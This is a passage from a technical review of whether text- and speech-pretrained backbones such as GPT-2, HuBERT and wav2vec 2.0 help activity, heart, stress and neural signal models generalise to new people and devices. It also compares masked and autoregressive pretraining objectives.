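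Text pretraining lets a model use a description, but this benefit is different from transferring patterns learned from language to signals. It would also help the watch team little, because a prompt describing the same watch and task for every window would not distinguish activities, and the team could give its classifier the minimum and maximum as ordinary numbers.

Prompts probably don't explain all of the text backbone's advantage. In pre-alignment, a frozen text backbone without prompts had 12 percent lower error than no backbone. Its layers had never trained on signals, so something they learned from text apparently helped with the numbers themselves. In post-alignment, the text backbone without prompts beat no backbone by 10 percent, but a trained random backbone with prompts beat it by 12 percent, so that result is not evidence that text pretraining helped.

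The router's behavior is further evidence for the role of prompts. Removing them reduced the share of patches from unseen datasets that it sent through the text backbone from 73 to 38 percent in pre-alignment and from 77 to 39 percent in post-alignment. An inaccurate prompt may also hurt performance. The PEMS prompt describes 48 months of hourly data, or about 35,000 time steps, but the dataset has 17,856. PEMS is one of the two datasets on which text weights lost in post-alignment, though they won there in pre-alignment with the same prompt.

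A stronger language model did not reliably help. Qiu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. On the unseen datasets, GPT-2 had the lowest error in pre-alignment (0.524, against 0.541 and 0.529 for the Qwen3 models), and the smaller Qwen3 had the lowest in post-alignment (0.525, against 0.541 for the larger one and 0.548 for GPT-2). These differences are about 4 percent at most and come from single runs. If knowledge of language were the main source of the gain, the stronger models would probably have had a clearer lead.

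Text pretraining could also help through activity names. In *STELLA*, Sivaroopan, Zomaya and Thilakarathna (2026) feed compressed motion data and a written task description to a frozen GPT-2, which then scores each candidate label, such as running or ironing, as text. They argue that a language model can use the meaning of these labels. A team could test this by replacing the names with arbitrary codes. If accuracy on new people stayed the same, the gain would not come from knowing what the words mean.

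### New regions of a city

*LLMODE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer increase under shift. It forecasts taxi traffic in New York, with 80 regions for training and another 80 for testing. The model passes the signal to Vicuna-7B, a frozen text model with about 7 billion weights. The control replaces Vicuna-7B with a six-layer transformer trained from random weights.

| | Absolute error, familiar regions | Absolute error, new regions | Squared error, familiar regions | Squared error, new regions |
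|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen text model | 0.0294 | 0.0801 | 0.0062 | 0.0396 |
| Random transformer, trained | 0.0301 | 0.0925 | 0.0065 | 0.0521 |
| Extra error of the random transformer | 2% | 15% | 5% | 32% |

The text model's advantage grew in absolute and relative terms. Two other text models gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on Vicuna. But the control differs from the text model in both size and pretraining, so the table can't separate their effects. A six-layer network may also overfit 80 regions in a way a frozen one cannot.

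The text model's advantage again depends on the baseline. tPatchGNN, a specialised forecaster trained from scratch, had an absolute error of 0.0830 on the new regions, only 4 percent above the text model's, but its squared error was 46 percent higher. As on the Wind dataset, the text model mostly helps by avoiding large errors. All the regions are in one city, so this test is closer to a new person wearing the same watch than to a new kind of sensor.

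### What pretraining can and cannot correct

To predict when pretraining should help, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish shifts that bring new kinds of input from shifts that only change how often familiar inputs occur. They argue that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to new inputs but does not remove biases in the fine-tuning data.

The reason is easiest to follow in their linear classifier, which has a weight vector w and labels y of −1 or 1. The gradient of its loss is

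$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y\,x}{1+e^{\,y\,w^{\top}x}}$$

Every term in the gradient is a multiple of a training input x. If a feature is zero in every training input, the gradient for its weight is zero at every step, and the weight keeps its initial value.

As an invented example, suppose the old watch filters out fast vibration, so a vibration feature is always zero in training. A negative score means walking and a positive one means climbing stairs. The new watch records vibration, and for one window of walking the feature is 3 while the other features contribute −1.5 to the score. With a random initial weight of 0.8 on vibration, the score is −1.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 0.9, and the classifier wrongly reports stairs. With a pretrained weight of 0.1, the score is −1.2, and the classifier correctly reports walking. The two classifiers can still agree on every window from the old watch, because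 the vibration feature is zero there.

Under the other kind of shift, the training data has no such gap for the initial weights to fill. If the data includes even a few slow stair climbers, training determines how the classifier uses speed, regardless of the initial weights.

| Change after training | Does it bring new inputs? | Should pretraining help? |
|---|---|---|
| A new watch records faster vibration | Yes | Possibly |
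| The sensor moves from wrist to ankle | Yes | Possibly |
| Most stair climbers are now slow | No, only different proportions | No |
| Users sit far more than the volunteers did | No, only different proportions | No |
| A still wrist now also means pushing a pram | No, the label has changed | No |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers, using shifts they had built. To change only proportions, they added a colour tint that matched the label in training but not in testing, or changed how common each class was. To create new inputs, they added tints that were absent from training or turned the pictures upside down. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on new inputs but almost none when only proportions changed, and this held when the strength of the bias varied.

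Natural shifts usually mix familiar-looking and unfamiliar-looking pictures, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell original photographs from shifted ones and used it to split each shifted collection into those two groups. On sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects, pretraining helped more with the unfamiliar-looking pictures. On a new set of ordinary photographs, it helped with neither group, possibly because those pictures were harder. The watch team could split recordings from the new watch in the same way and check whether pretraining helps mainly with the windows that look unlike the old ones.

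These results may not carry over to text-pretrained backbones. The theorem covers a linear classifier, and the experiments cover images. Also, the pretrained image models had trained on other images, which probably included many of the lighting conditions and styles missing from the fine-tuning data. A text model has never trained on vibration data, so its initial weights can differ from random ones without being any better suited to data from a new watch.

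Bias in the training data needs a remedy besides pretraining. On satellite photographs, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with retraining the last layer on data balanced across regions. The two methods corrected largely different errors, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

Fine-tuning on a small, carefully built dataset can also improve robustness. In a collection of portraits, 24 percent of the women were blond but 2 percent of the men, so models could use gender to predict hair colour. The small dataset had 64 pictures, built in pairs that showed the same woman with blond and with non-blond hair. A pretrained model fine-tuned on those 64 pictures was much more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole collection. Models trained from scratch on such pairs were also robust, but needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy.

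For the watch, the equivalent would be to ask each volunteer to climb the stairs and to walk, each both quickly and slowly. Speed would then no longer predict the label, and the team could test whether pretraining makes up for the small number of volunteers.

### Sensor classification on new people and devices

Few results on text-pretrained backbones directly address unseen domains. Bredikhin, Lalanda and Vega (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptive Human Activity Recognition via LLM Backbones*, adapted GPT-2 to accelerometer and gyroscope data with LoRA. To test transfer, they trained on four activity datasets, then fine-tuned on part of a held-out dataset, HHAR, which contains recordings from several phones and watches.

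| Share of HHAR used for training | F1, HHAR only | F1, four other datasets first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.81 | 80.89 |
| 10% | 93.52 | 93.68 |
| 20% | 95.46 | 94.53 |
| 80% | 98.36 | 97.43 |

The paper describes the HHAR-only model as trained from scratch, but that model also starts from GPT-2's text weights. The table therefore measures the effect of training on other activity data, which clearly helped with 1 percent of the HHAR data and slightly hurt with 20 percent or more. It does not compare text weights with random ones.

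Bredikhin and colleagues also report an F1 of 87.67 with no HHAR training data. This is hard to reconcile with the 80.89 they report after fine-tuning on 1 percent of that data. They name no target dataset for the higher score, so it may have been measured on the four source datasets. They split the data by percentage and use overlapping windows, so the same people and devices probably appear in both training and test sets. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues held out each of the two HHAR watches in turn, accuracy was only 71 and 62 percent.

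Studies of signal-pretrained networks have stronger controls. On all seven activity datasets in *Self-supervised Learning for Human Activity Recognition* (2022), a network pretrained on 700,000 person-days of accelerometer recordings beat the same network trained from scratch. The median relative gain in F1 was 18.4 percent, but the gain on the largest dataset was 2.5 percent. A random forest, a simpler method, beat the from-scratch network on six of the seven datasets. The pretrained network's median gain over the random forest was 8.5 percent, which is the more useful number for a team deciding what to build.

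Results on brain recordings are less consistent. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares pretrained networks with fully random ones on people held out of training. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). On one dataset, the pretrained model REVE scored 0.793, while three random versions of it scored between 0.687 and 0.696. Another pretrained model, BIOT, scored 0.836 when distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and its random version scored 0.835. The interval for that difference was −4.6 to 6.0 percentage points. Both tests put a small classifier on top of the network, and a high score from random weights suggests that pretraining adds little on that task.

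Preprocessing can matter more than whether the weights are pretrained. *Do sEMG Foundation Models Improve Cross-Subject Generalisation?* (2026) tests how well models pretrained on muscle signals classify the gestures of new people. One of them, PhysioWave, reached 20 percent accuracy on a public dataset with its original preprocessing and 85 percent with preprocessing tuned for the task. Comparing a pretrained model with a from-scratch control would therefore be almost useless for measuring the effect of pretraining if the two used different filters or scaling.

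Labelled data from the new device can also remove most of the benefit of pretraining, because the device is no longer an unseen domain once the model has been fine-tuned on its recordings. *Sedentary Behavior Classification for Wearable Sensors with a CNN-BiLSTM Model* transfers a classifier from a hip-worn research device to a smartwatch. With the smartwatch on the hip, the pretrained network performed well almost immediately, but a randomly initialised one reached a similar level after about 20 epochs.

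The protocol in *HeteroWear* (2026) is a good model for the watch team. It compares a network trained from scratch with one pretrained on other datasets, using the same held-out people, validation people, classifier settings and stopping rule for both. On two of its datasets, it holds out each of nine people in turn and keeps all of that person's windows out of training and validation. The team could add a text-pretrained backbone to this design, with a randomly initialized backbone of the same size, also trained, as its control, and give both the same prompt or none.

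## Speech-pretrained backbones on sensor signals

Unlike text models, speech models train almost entirely on measured signals, usually air pressure sampled 16,000 times a second. The argument for reusing them is that speech and wearable recordings share features. A vowel repeats with each opening of the vocal folds, and a consonant such as "t" is a short burst. Similarly, a wrist recording of walking repeats with each step, about twice a second, and spikes when each heel lands. Filters learned on speech might therefore also help distinguish walking on stairs from walking on level ground.

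The speech models that researchers have mostly tried on sensor data are trained with a masked objective, whereas GPT-2 is trained with an autoregressive one. A comparison between them would therefore not separate the effect of the source domain from the effect of the training objective.

### How wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT work

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, feed the raw waveform to seven convolutional layers, which slide short learned filters along the signal. The layers also shorten the sequence, by factors of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, so one embedding comes out for every 320 readings, or 20 milliseconds. Each embedding depends on 400 readings. A recording of L readings therefore gives

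$$N = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{L - 400}{320} \right\rfloor$$

embeddings, or 499 for ten seconds of speech. These convolutional layers are the input layer. The backbone behind them is a transformer with 12 layers in the base model and 24 in the large one.

During pretraining, the model hides about 49 percent of the embeddings, in stretches averaging 0.3 seconds, and puts the same trained vector in every gap. At each hidden position t, the backbone outputs a vector c_t and has to identify the missing embedding among 101 candidates. The right answer q_t is a codebook version of the hidden embedding, and the 100 wrong ones come from other hidden positions in the same recording. The main loss is

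$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(c_t, q_t)/0.1)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\text{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/0.1)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over all 101 candidates. If the similarity is 0.8 for the right candidate and 0.2 for each wrong one, the right one gets a probability of 0.80 and the loss is 0.22. Guessing at random would give 4.6.

Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) kept this network in *HuBERT* but changed the training target. They first grouped the 20-millisecond frames into 100 clusters, using a standard summary of each frame's spectrum, and trained the model to predict the cluster number of each masked frame. This is the masked objective from text, with cluster numbers in place of words. For a second round of training, they made new labels by clustering the frames into 500 groups, using embeddings from the model's sixth layer.

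Pretraining helps on speech itself, though less when labels are plentiful. Baevski and colleagues' large model, trained from scratch on 960 hours of transcribed audio, had a word error rate of 4.6 percent on the harder LibriSpeech test set. Pretraining it first on the same audio without transcripts reduced the rate to 4.1 percent, and pretraining it on 53,200 hours reduced it to 3.3 percent. On the easier test set, the three rates were 2.1, 2.0 and 1.8 percent.

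### An early attempt with a word recogniser

Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021), in *Voice2Series*, reused a speech model for other signals without changing its weights. They trained a small network to recognise 35 spoken words in one-second clips, froze it, and learned only a fixed pattern to add to the input. The pattern θ is the same for every series:

$$x' = \text{Pad}(x) + M \odot \theta$$

Pad extends the series x with zeros to the 16,000 readings the recogniser expects, and M is 1 over the padding and 0 over the real readings. The recogniser still outputs probabilities for words, so for a heart dataset with two classes, the researchers assign 17 random words to each class and average their probabilities.

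The evaluation used 30 public datasets with standard training and test splits, so the results measure in-distribution performance. The method averaged 89.4 percent accuracy, compared with 88.0 percent for the best published result on each dataset, and it matched or beat that result on 19 of the 30. The paper reports the best of up to 50 settings for each dataset, which could account for a gain of this size.

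Ordinary fine-tuning of the recogniser reached only 57.6 percent, but that baseline seems to have failed to train. It scored 9.5 percent on a dataset with seven classes, where guessing would give about 14 percent. It also scored 100 percent on FordB, where the best published result was 92.9 percent, which casts some doubt on the evaluation.

Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that the error on the new task is at most the recogniser's error on speech plus 2√K times a Wasserstein distance between the network's outputs on speech and on the adapted signals, where K is the number of words. The distance they measured averages about 1.83, so the bound for 35 words is about 21.8. Their error measure cannot exceed √2, about 1.41, so the bound does not limit the error.

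Their comparison of source datasets is more useful. The same architecture reached 89.4 percent after training on spoken words, 84.5 on 2,000 clips of environmental sounds, and 80.7 on AudioSet, which has about 2 million clips of many kinds, so more source data did not guarantee better transfer. The researchers suggest that one-second words worked best because they are about as long as short time series. They did not test a recogniser with random weights, so the experiment does not show how much the speech training contributed.

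### Frozen speech features for movement, heart rhythm and mood

Narain and colleagues at Apple passed sensor recordings through the large versions of two speech models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, with all weights frozen. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the resulting features. The probe was either a single linear layer or a small multilayer network.

The table gives F1 for the five movement tests. Each speech score is the best of four model-probe combinations, and each accelerometer score is the best of the two or three models with a result.

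| Test | Window | Best speech features | Best accelerometer-pretrained model | Random forest, hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2, wrist | 10 s | 73.6 | 85.4 | 66.6 |
| Opportunity, wrist | 10 s | 50.8 | 69.1 | 33.4 |
| HHAR, wrist | 2 s | 74.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| MotionSense, waist | 2 s | 93.4 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
| PAMAP2, leg | 2 s | 60.5 | 60.2 | 67.0 |

Speech features did better than accelerometer pretraining on the two-second windows, but only slightly on the leg data, where a random forest beat both. On the ten-second wrist windows, the kind the watch team has, speech features did worse than accelerometer pretraining by 12 and 18 points.

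The results on heart rhythm and mood favour speech features more strongly. For detecting arrhythmia from ten seconds of a heart recording, the best probe on speech features had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for the best model pretrained on heart recordings. However, a supervised network without pretraining had 0.93, so pretraining on heart recordings did not help by this measure, and speech features improved on the supervised network by only 0.04. For classifying mood from one minute of pulse data, the AUROC was 0.82 with speech features, 0.70 with the best pulse-pretrained model and 0.62 with the supervised network.

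These comparisons have three weaknesses. Narain and colleagues took many of the baseline scores from other papers, so the networks, tuning and probes differ along with the pretraining data. Only the ten-second movement tests explicitly use people who were not in the training data, and speech features lost on those tests. For the two-second tests, Narain and colleagues describe five-fold cross-validation but don't state whether the same person can appear in both training and test data.

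The most important missing baseline is a speech network with random weights. Random filters can be very good feature extractors for time series. ROCKET, an established classifier, applies thousands of random convolutions to a series and trains a linear classifier on the results. A randomly initialised wav2vec 2.0 might therefore score well on the same tests, and these results don't show how much better the speech weights would do.

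*Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a suitable control, designed for models of brain recordings. It compares each frozen pretrained encoder with a frozen random copy on 34 datasets, then adds classical signal descriptors to both and measures how much of the pretrained encoder's advantage remains. This second step would matter for speech features on movement data, since hand-designed features alone performed best on the leg recordings.

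### How much of the speech model the sensor data use

Narain and colleagues got their best results from the early transformer layers and concluded that the convolutional filters before them are especially relevant to sensor data. The lengths of their inputs point the same way. They doubled the number of readings in the two-second windows to make them long enough for the speech models, and they do not mention resampling the others. Applying the formula for N to one channel gives:

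| Test | Readings passed to the model | Tokens reaching the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Movement, 2 s at 100 readings a second, doubled | 400 | 1 |
| Movement, 10 s at 100 readings a second | 1,000 | 2 |
| Heart rhythm, 10 s at 250 readings a second | 2,500 | 7 |
| Pulse, 60 s at 64 readings a second | 3,840 | 11 |

If these lengths are right, the transformer received only one token per channel in the two-second tests, so its attention layers had no other tokens to attend to. A backbone trained on sequences of several hundred tokens could hardly contribute much with a single token. The success on those tests would then come mostly from the convolutional layers, which have about 4 million of the large model's 317 million weights.

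Text transfer usually discards the input layer and copies the backbone. With a speech model, the watch team might get most of the benefit by copying the convolutional input layers and discarding the transformer, which would take a small fraction of the computation. The team could check this by training the same probe on the output of the convolutional layers and on the output of the first transformer layer, then repeating both tests with random weights in the speech model.

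The short inputs may also explain why speech filters respond to movement at all. A speech model treats 1,000 readings, here ten seconds of movement, as a sixteenth of a second of sound, so walking at two steps a second becomes a vibration at 320 cycles a second, well within the range of speech. Resampling the recording to 16,000 readings a second would preserve the two steps a second, but each token would cover only 25 milliseconds, during which a wrist barely changes speed. The team should treat the playback rate as a setting to tune, since a change of sampling rate between watches will also shift every frequency the filters receive.

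### Stress detection with and without new people

Two studies used the same stress dataset, WESAD, but reached different conclusions. WESAD has recordings from 15 people during a neutral baseline period, a stressful task and amusing videos.

Phukan, Behera and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Speech and More*, extracted features from the last layer of nine frozen speech models. On a three-class heart-recording task, a convolutional classifier reached 57.8 percent accuracy on the raw signal, 67.8 on HuBERT features and 87.3 on features from Whisper, a multilingual speech recogniser. Multilingual models did best overall, which the researchers attribute to the variety of the models' training data. But Whisper also differs from HuBERT in its training objective, and the other two multilingual models are several times larger. A speaker-recognition network with 4.2 million weights scored 76.7 percent,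 higher than HuBERT, which has 95 million weights.

The raw-signal baseline is weak, since a classifier that always predicted WESAD's "baseline" label would do nearly as well. That label covers about 54 percent of windows, going by the shares in the other study. The windows last five seconds and start two seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share three seconds of signal. The researchers do not state that their five folds keep each person's windows together, so the training data may well have included near-copies of test windows.

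In *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, Simon and Chetouani (2026) trained the same kind of simple classifier on features from HuBERT and from two signal-pretrained models. They used six channels from a wrist device and held out one person at a time.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, frozen | 76.7 | 67.7 |
| MOMENT (signal-pretrained), frozen | 77.1 | 67.3 |
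| Chronos-2 (signal-pretrained), frozen | 81.2 | 73.9 |
| Random forest, statistical features | 80.7 | 75.4 |
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 84.0 | 77.1 |

On people not seen in training, HuBERT did worse than both models trained without pretraining. It did about as well as MOMENT, which was pretrained on time series, so that kind of pretraining did not guarantee better features either. The input may have put HuBERT at a disadvantage, because Simon and Chetouani reduced every channel to four readings a second and then interpolated up to HuBERT's 16,000. If the interpolated signal kept its original duration, each token covered a tenth of the interval between two readings, and HuBERT's input was almost entirely straight lines.

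HuBERT was more useful for finding similar recordings. For each window, the researchers used HuBERT features, without labels, to retrieve the 16 most similar windows from the same person's recordings, then used a summary of them to adjust the from-scratch transformer. Accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.9 percent, or 87.9 with MOMENT. When retrieval was limited to that person's earlier windows and other people's recordings, accuracy with HuBERT was 85.3 percent. With only other people's recordings, it fell to 77.9 percent, below the unadjusted transformer. The speech features were apparently good at matching windows from the same person but poor at matching windows across people. A watch could therefore benefit from this method only after a customer had worn it for a while.

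None of these studies includes a text-pretrained backbone, so they cannot rank text against speech as a source for sensor data.

*VeV* (2026), one of the few papers to test on new objects, compares ways of predicting how a crate vibrates at a given point. Two of its methods adapt the pretrained audio models WavLM and BEATs. Both were comparatively robust, sometimes scoring higher on unseen crates than on familiar set-ups. Higher scores on unseen data probably mean that the test was easier, so the unseen crates may simply vibrate more predictably. The other methods were data-driven synthesis, generation from video and physical simulation, so we can learn little from their scores about how much the pretrained weights helped.

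### Moving wav2vec 2.0 to neural recordings

The clearest comparison of pretrained and randomly initialised speech-model weights on a sensor signal uses recordings from brain implants. In *Teaching Wav2Vec2 the Language of the Brain*, Fiedler, Hermann and colleagues (2025) used data from one paralysed patient who attempted to speak 10,850 sentences. The data give the activity at each electrode every 20 milliseconds, the same time step as wav2vec 2.0. They replaced the model's convolutional layers with a new recurrent network and kept its transformer and output layer. The output layer already produced letters because the weights came from a version fine-tuned to transcribe English.

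They tried 45 designs for the new input network under each of three training methods. The table gives the best run for each method, with error rates in percent. A run counts as failed if its character error rate was 100 percent or more.

| Training method | Character error | Word error | Failed runs out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech weights, all trained | 18.5 | 31.0 | 0 |
| Speech weights, frozen | 34.5 | 53.3 | 14 |
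| Random weights, all trained | 39.0 | 66.2 | 13 |

Pretraining halved the character error, and the result does not depend on a single design, since 40 of the 45 fine-tuned runs had a lower word error than the best run of either other method. Freezing the backbone lost most of the gain, and a frozen backbone worked only if the new input network could produce suitable embeddings for it.

The from-scratch runs were probably weaker than they needed to be. Fiedler and colleagues trained roughly 95 million weights on 7,920 sentences without tuning the settings separately, and 13 failures suggest that training was unstable. A much smaller recurrent network from the group that collected the data had a word error rate of 23.8 percent with a language model. Fiedler and colleagues' best comparable run had 28.6 percent, with less training data and a different test set. As with text weights, the pretrained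 network easily beat the same network trained from random weights but did not beat a small specialised model.

This is also close to the best possible case for speech weights. The patient was trying to speak, so what the transformer had learned about which sounds follow which and how sounds map to letters still applied. Neither applies to wrist data. The test sentences came from the same patient on the same recording days as the training data, so the experiment gives no evidence about new people.

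In *BrainWhisperer*, Boccato, Olak and Ferrante (2026) adapted a large pretrained speech recogniser to brain recordings and found that training on several datasets together improved results on each. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) reports a marked improvement from adding small language models that accept audio, alongside an encoder pretrained on neural data.

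### Matching the pretraining data to the test data

Speech researchers have studied how the source of pretraining data affects performance under distribution shift more carefully than sensor researchers have. In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) pretrained models on different combinations of audiobooks, TED talks and telephone calls. They fine-tuned each model on ten hours of transcribed speech from one of these sources, then tested it on all three and on other, unseen sources. Models without pretraining failed to train on ten hours of speech.

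To separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount, they fixed the total at 450 hours and varied the mix of TED talks and audiobooks. The table gives the word error rate on audiobooks.

| Audiobooks in pretraining | Fine-tuned on TED talks | Fine-tuned on audiobooks | Fine-tuned on phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.1 | 16.1 | 28.7 |
| 25% | 16.0 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 14.5 | 11.5 | 18.3 |
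| 75% | 14.2 | 11.0 | 18.8 |
| 100% | 15.7 | 10.8 | 18.9 |

When speech models were tested on audiobooks, replacing a quarter of the TED talks in their pretraining data with audiobooks gave most of the benefit of audiobook pretraining in every comparison. For models fine-tuned on transcribed TED talks, pretraining on a mixture of the two worked better than pretraining on audiobooks alone, so it helped to include data similar to both the fine-tuning set and the test set. In a larger experiment, pretraining on unlabelled recordings from the test domain closed 66 to 73 percent of the gap between models fine-tuned on labelled data from another domain and models fine-tuned on labelled data from the test domain.

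Pretraining on more sources also helped on sources that were not used in pretraining or fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on TED talks had a word error rate of 31.8 to 44.1 percent on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, when pretrained on a single source, and 28.4 percent when pretrained on all three. The combined set was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

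For the watch team, the nearest equivalent is to have a few people wear the new watch, without labelling their activities, and add those recordings to the pretraining data. They may need many hours of recordings. When Hsu and colleagues took a model pretrained on TED talks and continued pretraining on audiobooks, ten hours of audiobooks reduced the error only from 23.1 to 21.8 percent, while 100 hours reduced it to 18.8 percent and 960 hours to 13.9 percent. Hours of speech aren't equivalent to hours of movement, but an afternoon of recordings is unlikely to be enough to adapt a speech model to the new watch.

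## Choosing between autoregressive and masked pretraining

The watch team can't tell which objective is better by comparing GPT-2 with HuBERT, because the models also differ in source domain. The objective still matters after the team has picked a source model, because the team can pretrain the copied backbone further on unlabelled signals, and the final task may resemble one objective more than the other.

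### Objective alignment

The network has an objective in the source training, in any further pretraining on signal tokens, and in the final task. Objective alignment is how similar these objectives are. It is enough to compare them on the context the network may use for each prediction (earlier tokens only or tokens on both sides) and on what it has to produce (such as a token, a raw reading or a label).

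Some projects keep the same training objective throughout. Cheng and colleagues' CrossTimeNet starts from BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words, and continues by filling in hidden signal tokens. *Advancing Time Series Classification with Multimodal Language Modeling* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds InstructTime on GPT-2 and uses next-token prediction at all three stages. *GaitFM* (2026) also keeps its objective but starts from images. Its network first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of 1.28 million photographs, then hidden parts of 1.41 million windows of walking data from about 4,000 people.

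### What alignment predicts

Autoregressive pretraining should suit forecasting better, since next-token training is already a small-scale version of the task. Masked pretraining rarely includes this task. If training hides nine of the 20 tokens in the watch window at random, only one of the 167,960 possible masks hides the last nine.

For gap filling, the masked objective has the advantage. The lowest average loss that any predictor can reach is the conditional entropy H, and extra context can't raise it:

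$$H(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i}) \le H(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The left side is the lowest possible loss when predicting a token from the tokens before and after it, and the right side is the lowest possible loss when using only the tokens before it.

The choice is less clear for classification. In an autoregressive network, the first token's embedding contains nothing about the rest of the window, so averaging all 20 embeddings mixes some that reflect most of the window with others that reflect little of it. In a masked network, every embedding can draw on the whole window. But the last embedding of an autoregressive network can too, so a classifier that uses only that embedding has access to the same information. Alignment therefore gives the watch team a weak reason to prefer masked pretraining, and the team could remove part of that reason by having its classifier use only the last embedding.

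### Evidence on the source objective

CrossTimeNet comes closest to directly comparing autoregressive and masked pretraining on sensor data. It mixed windows from an activity, a sleep and a heart dataset, and turned each patch into a codebook token. It gave every token the embedding of a randomly chosen word from BERT's vocabulary, pretrained on the mixture, and fine-tuned on each dataset's labels. Accuracy varied by less than 0.7 points across three random word assignments, so the meanings of the words don't explain the results.

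They then compared GPT-2 with BERT, and two small transformers that had no text pretraining. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Starting weights | Objective on signal tokens | Activity | Sleep | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two layers | Autoregressive | 85.68 | 80.01 | 26.04 |
| Random, two layers | Masked | 76.18 | 79.59 | 16.50 |
| GPT-2 text weights | Autoregressive | 92.58 | 83.53 | 41.01 |
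| BERT text weights | Masked | 93.35 | 85.41 | 43.78 |

BERT did better than GPT-2 on all three datasets, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to BERT's use of context from both sides. However, of the two small transformers, the one with one-sided context did better, and by more than nine points on two datasets, so two-sided context is not an advantage in general. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in their training text and vocabulary, and either could account for the small gaps between them.

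The table doesn't show the effect of alignment, because in every row the source training either matches the signal pretraining or is missing. A test would need GPT-2 weights with masked signal pretraining and BERT weights with autoregressive signal pretraining.

The comparison also doesn't measure the value of text weights, since the small transformers have two layers and base BERT has 12. The small transformers are poor baselines too, because an ordinary transformer trained from scratch reached 91.21 percent on the activity data, well above both. Cheng and colleagues do compare BERT's text weights with random weights in the same architecture, and the text weights did better at classification and forecasting.

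The activity scores probably measure performance on people not seen in training, because the 2,947 test windows match the dataset's standard test set, which holds out nine of its 30 volunteers. All 30 carried the same kind of phone, so the scores don't measure transfer to a different device. BERT's 0.8-point lead over GPT-2 on nine people is weak evidence for choosing it.

Alignment favours autoregressive text models for forecasting, and some evidence supports this. *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining* reports that a single linear layer can turn Qwen3's frozen embeddings of ordinary text into number sequences that resemble real time series and support simple forecasts. It also finds, as Roger and colleagues did, that gradients agree early in training when the model starts from text-pretrained weights, but not when it starts from random ones. The comparison does not show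 that the autoregressive objective produced this structure, because it includes no masked text model and any long training on text might have had the same effect.

A backbone pretrained with masking can still be used for forecasting. CrossTimeNet had a lower squared error than a randomly initialised network with a language model's architecture on all six forecasting datasets, although its tokeniser and signal pretraining may account for some of that. Riachi and colleagues found a lasting gain in forecasting from the text-pretrained weights of T5, whose training combines elements of both objectives. T5's encoder reads text with stretches removed, and its decoder generates the missing words one token at a time.

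### Evidence on pretraining with signal tokens

*Hypnos* provides the cleanest comparison so far. It tokenises eight kinds of signal, including brain, heart and breathing recordings, from more than 20,000 nights of sleep, and trains a transformer from random weights to predict the next second's tokens. A model trained on the same tokens with a masked objective performed about as well. A model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of the raw signal performed worse.

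What the network had to predict mattered more than the context it could use. The paper's explanation starts from the randomness of body signals. Suppose the next heartbeat is equally likely to come after 0.6 or 1.0 seconds. A network that minimises squared error on the raw readings does best by predicting the average of the two possible signals, which has two half-height beats and which no heart would produce. A network that predicts tokens can instead give each plausible token a probability of one half.

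The autoregressive version also classified well, contrary to what alignment would suggest. The researchers averaged its embeddings over 30 seconds and trained one linear layer to label sleep stages. They measured agreement with human experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On a group of sleepers represented in training, it scored 0.811, against 0.806 for the better of two specialised networks trained from scratch. On a group absent from training, the scores were 0.799 and 0.753. The advantage grew from 0.005 to 0.046 on the unseen group, though the networks also differ in architecture.

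The team also has to choose how much of the input to hide in masked pretraining. BERT's text training hides 15 percent of tokens, and CrossTimeNet hides more. Neighbouring patches of a signal resemble each other, so a network can often predict a hidden patch from the ones beside it without learning anything about the wider window. With three of the watch's 20 tokens hidden, a hidden token away from the ends has both neighbours visible 80 percent of the time. That falls to 32 percent with nine hidden and 16 percent with 12 hidden.

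| Share of tokens hidden | Activity | Sleep | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 89.14 | 83.46 | 20.81 |
| 30% | 91.87 | 83.32 | 22.22 |
| 45% | 89.28 | 84.00 | 24.30 |
| 60% | 79.44 | 83.95 | 19.40 |

Cheng and colleagues write that accuracy peaks at a masking ratio of around 45 percent on all three datasets and drops sharply at 60 percent. Their figures support this only for the heart data. Activity accuracy was highest at 30 percent, and sleep accuracy hardly changed. The scores are close to those the paper reports for a frozen backbone with a linear classifier, so they may be a poor guide to how a fully fine-tuned model would perform. The watch team should tune the ratio, starting near 30 percent.

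### Several objectives on the walking of new patients

Dey and Paez-Granados (2026), in *On the Role of Inductive Bias in Time-Series Pretraining*, compared objectives on the walking patterns of 230 people with spinal cord injuries, and held out ten people for testing. Their model, PathoFM, is a small transformer trained from random weights with three objectives at once:

- **Gap filling** hides 80 percent of a 100-step window, in stretches of 4 to 16 steps.
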